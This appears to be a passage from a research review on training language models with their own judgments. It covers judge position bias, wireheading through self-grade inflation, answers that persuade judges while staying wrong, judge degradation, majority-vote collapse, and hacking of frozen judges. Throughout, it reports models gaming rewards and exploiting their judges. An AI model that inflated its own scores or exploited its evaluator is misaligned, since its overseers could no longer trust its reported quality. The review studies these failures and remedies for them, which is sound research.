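Newer models still have this bias, and repeating the judgment doesn't reveal it. *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) describes an AI agent that makes explainer videos by writing code. The agent revised its own instructions, and the same model compared videos made under the old and new instructions. On the four topics used for the revision, the videos made under the new instructions won 11 of 12 votes. When Lin repeated the judging three times over all eight topics, they won every topic each time.

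Sorting the votes by order gave a different picture:

| Position of the new version | Votes won |
|---|---|
| Second | 48 of 48 |
| First | 14 of 24 |

The judge had picked the second video 81% of the time, and two other judges did so 67% and 62% of the time. The program held three votes per topic and alternated the order, always starting with the new version second, so the new version came second in two of the three votes. When it came first, it won 14 of 24 votes, which is too few to rule out chance.

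The mistake could have been serious, because the new scripts had dropped thirteen facts and added only six. Lin changed the program to count only the votes in which each side appeared first, which was the weaker position. The new version then won five topics and tied three. This case covers only one system and eight topics, but it shows why a consistent judge can still be unfair.

Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders exposes this bias, but it can't reveal a preference the judge doesn't have. If the judge always picks the second answer, its two verdicts disagree on every pair and the model learns nothing.

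### Grading itself higher

A model that receives its own grade as a reward can get more reward by raising the grade than by improving the answer. Researchers call this manipulation of the reward measurement "wireheading". In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in three ways. In the first, an outside measure determined the reward. In the second, the models also graded themselves, but the grades did not affect the reward. In the third, the models' own grades were the reward.

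The third method severely inflated Llama's grades for its own news summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. Its grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grades did not affect the reward.

Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed some of the inflation but left a large gap. Part of that gap may come from measuring quality with ROUGE, a word-overlap score that is far below 1 even for good summaries. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is more informative, because both models wrote grades in the same way. Inflation was much smaller on tasks with clear answers, at about 0.20 for classifying film reviews. Inflation didn't always stop the model from learning, since Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic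 while inflating its grades.

The experiment made grade inflation unusually easy because training reinforced the grade along with the answer, so the model only had to learn to write a high number. Methods that train only the answers remove this shortcut, although a judge that shares the model's weights can still become more lenient as a side effect.

A model that compares its answers gains nothing by inflating every score, because the answers stay in the same order. GRPO partly protects self-rating too, by subtracting the group's average rating, as long as training doesn't reinforce the ratings themselves. But if every rating reaches 10, the answers tie and the model stops learning.

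### Answers that convince the judge

An answer can still convince the judge without being correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics with DPO, using the model's own true/false verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The reward caused the judge's acceptance rate to rise relative to accuracy. When Zhou used the answer key for the reward instead and changed nothing else, the gap between the two hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than before, so a length limit wouldn't have prevented them.

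Other judges were also more likely to accept the new errors. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 57% of those it gave afterwards. When judges from three model families all had to agree, they still accepted 55%. Adding judges helps less when they accept the same mistakes.

The 20% accuracy is artificially low because Zhou made the model answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy also limits how misleading the judge can be. Let a be the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

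$$(1-a)f - am \leq 1-a.$$

Accuracy before training was 21%, so the excess could be at most about 79 points, and it reached 73.5. With written reasoning, accuracy was 84% and the excess was only 8.6 points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong.

Nobody has repeated this experiment with self-preference. Comparing answers can place a convincing error beside a correct answer, which may help the judge detect the conflict. But if training makes that error more common, fewer groups of candidates will contain a correct answer. When every candidate is wrong, self-preference still rewards one of them unless the judge can reject the whole group.

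Zhou reduced the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before evaluating the candidate. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. Training on these verdicts also prevented the inflation.

This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems on its own. It protects less when the judge would make the same error, as the models in Jin and colleagues' medical experiment usually did. A self-preference judge could also solve the problem before reading the candidate answers, but the same limitation would apply.

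### When training makes the judge worse

A bad reward can also damage the model's ability to judge, because the same weights produce both its answers and its verdicts. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by corrupting some of a model's verdicts.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to answer safely using its own judgments. The model wrote five answers to each question and judged each one safe or unsafe, and it was then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. GPT-5 provided the reference verdicts. At the start of training, 89.9% of the model's answers were safe and 84.8% of its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's.

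The researchers then flipped some of the correct verdicts, but only in the first of three rounds. They also ran a control in which a frozen judge took over after the first round, while the model kept learning and writing new answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in safe answers.

| Correct verdicts flipped | Verdict accuracy in round 1 | Change over all three rounds | Change after round 1, judge updated | Change after round 1, judge frozen |
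|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 | not listed | not listed |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Training went from slightly helpful to clearly harmful as verdict accuracy fell from about 81% to 72%. With 15% of the correct verdicts flipped, the first round lowered safety by about half a point. The next two rounds lowered it by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 when the judge was frozen.

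Zhu and colleagues explain this with the direction of the weight updates. Suppose training moves the weights θ by a small step η against the gradient g, which it computes from the faulty verdicts. The judge's own loss, which is lower for a more accurate judge, changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{judge}}(\theta)\cdot g.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so the judge's loss rises. The less accurate judge then supplies the next round's rewards. The proof covers only one step, so the evidence that the decline continues comes from the experiments.

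The decline can happen without deliberate corruption. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with verdicts that were 71.8% accurate, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. It improved consistently only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts, which would raise their accuracy to about 80%. The researchers also showed that manipulating the training prompts alone could trigger a decline, so the source of the prompts matters even when they come without answers.

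These experiments used self-verification, and their percentages don't apply to self-preference. About 90% of the answers were safe at the start, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time, while random guessing between a better and a worse answer is right half the time. The same feedback could still occur with self-preference, since the model would still use the same weights to answer and judge. The accuracy at which pairwise training becomes harmful is unknown.

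### When agreement is the reward

A model can become less accurate during training when its reward doesn't depend on correctness. Shafayat and colleagues used majority voting to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first it improved almost as fast as a model trained with an answer key, and its accuracy on competition problems roughly doubled. On the hardest training set, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

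After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned the highest possible reward, because all its answers agreed.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar result in a small test with 64 multiple-choice questions, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model came to choose mostly the same letter. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this collapse, but restoring variety after the model had collapsed took a larger bonus.

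Under self-preference, a model that began giving a stock answer to every question would be rewarded only if that answer won comparisons with real attempts, because agreement isn't rewarded directly. But if all the candidates became identical, no comparison could favour a different answer. Rewarding the judge for consistency, as SERL does, creates a similar risk.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. Stopping early worked well, and an answer key for 1% of the training questions was enough to find a good stopping point. Training only on the easiest third of the questions, which can be identified by how often the model's answers agree, delayed the collapse. Taking the majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained kept training stable and reached comparable accuracy, much as freezing the judge did for Zhu and colleagues.

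### What freezing the judge can't fix

A frozen judge can't get worse, but the model in training can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against several frozen judges, all separate from the model in training. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of 12 combinations. The larger model gained 5.4 points when trained with an answer key. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

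Freezing the judge can also limit improvement. *J-Zero* (2026) found that continued gains depended on training the judge alongside the model, because a fixed judge eventually stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones. That judge was a separate reward model, so updating it didn't carry the same risk as updating a judge that shares the model's weights.

A compromise is to update the judge slowly. One version of the method in *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its training answers from a teacher whose weights gradually follow the model's. This version stayed stable on two mathematics datasets where three methods that rewarded a model using only its own outputs collapsed. When the teacher was kept fixed instead, its answers were less accurate and the results were clearly worse.

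Zhu and colleagues tried to protect the judge without freezing it. At the start of each round, their program finds the weight changes that would most directly affect the verdicts on 16 sample answers. It then halves that part of every update. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B's final share of safe answers was 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below the 88.6% it had before training. On three stronger models, the method lowered results by 0.2 to 0.3 points when training was already stable.

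With manipulated prompts, freezing the judge worked better for Llama-3.1-8B (87.7% against 85.2%) but worse for Qwen2.5-7B (79.4% against 81.7%). In every case the model ended below its starting point. Halving the updates also can't correct a judge that was unreliable from the start.

A small set of outside labels can at least help detect the problem. With only 32 labelled answers, Zhu and colleagues estimated the judge's accuracy at 90.5% after a healthy run and 73.3% after a failing one, close to the true figures of 91.1% and 74.4%. For self-preference, the labels would have to cover pairs of the model's latest answers, because a judge that did well on the original answers may do badly on those the model has learned to write during training.
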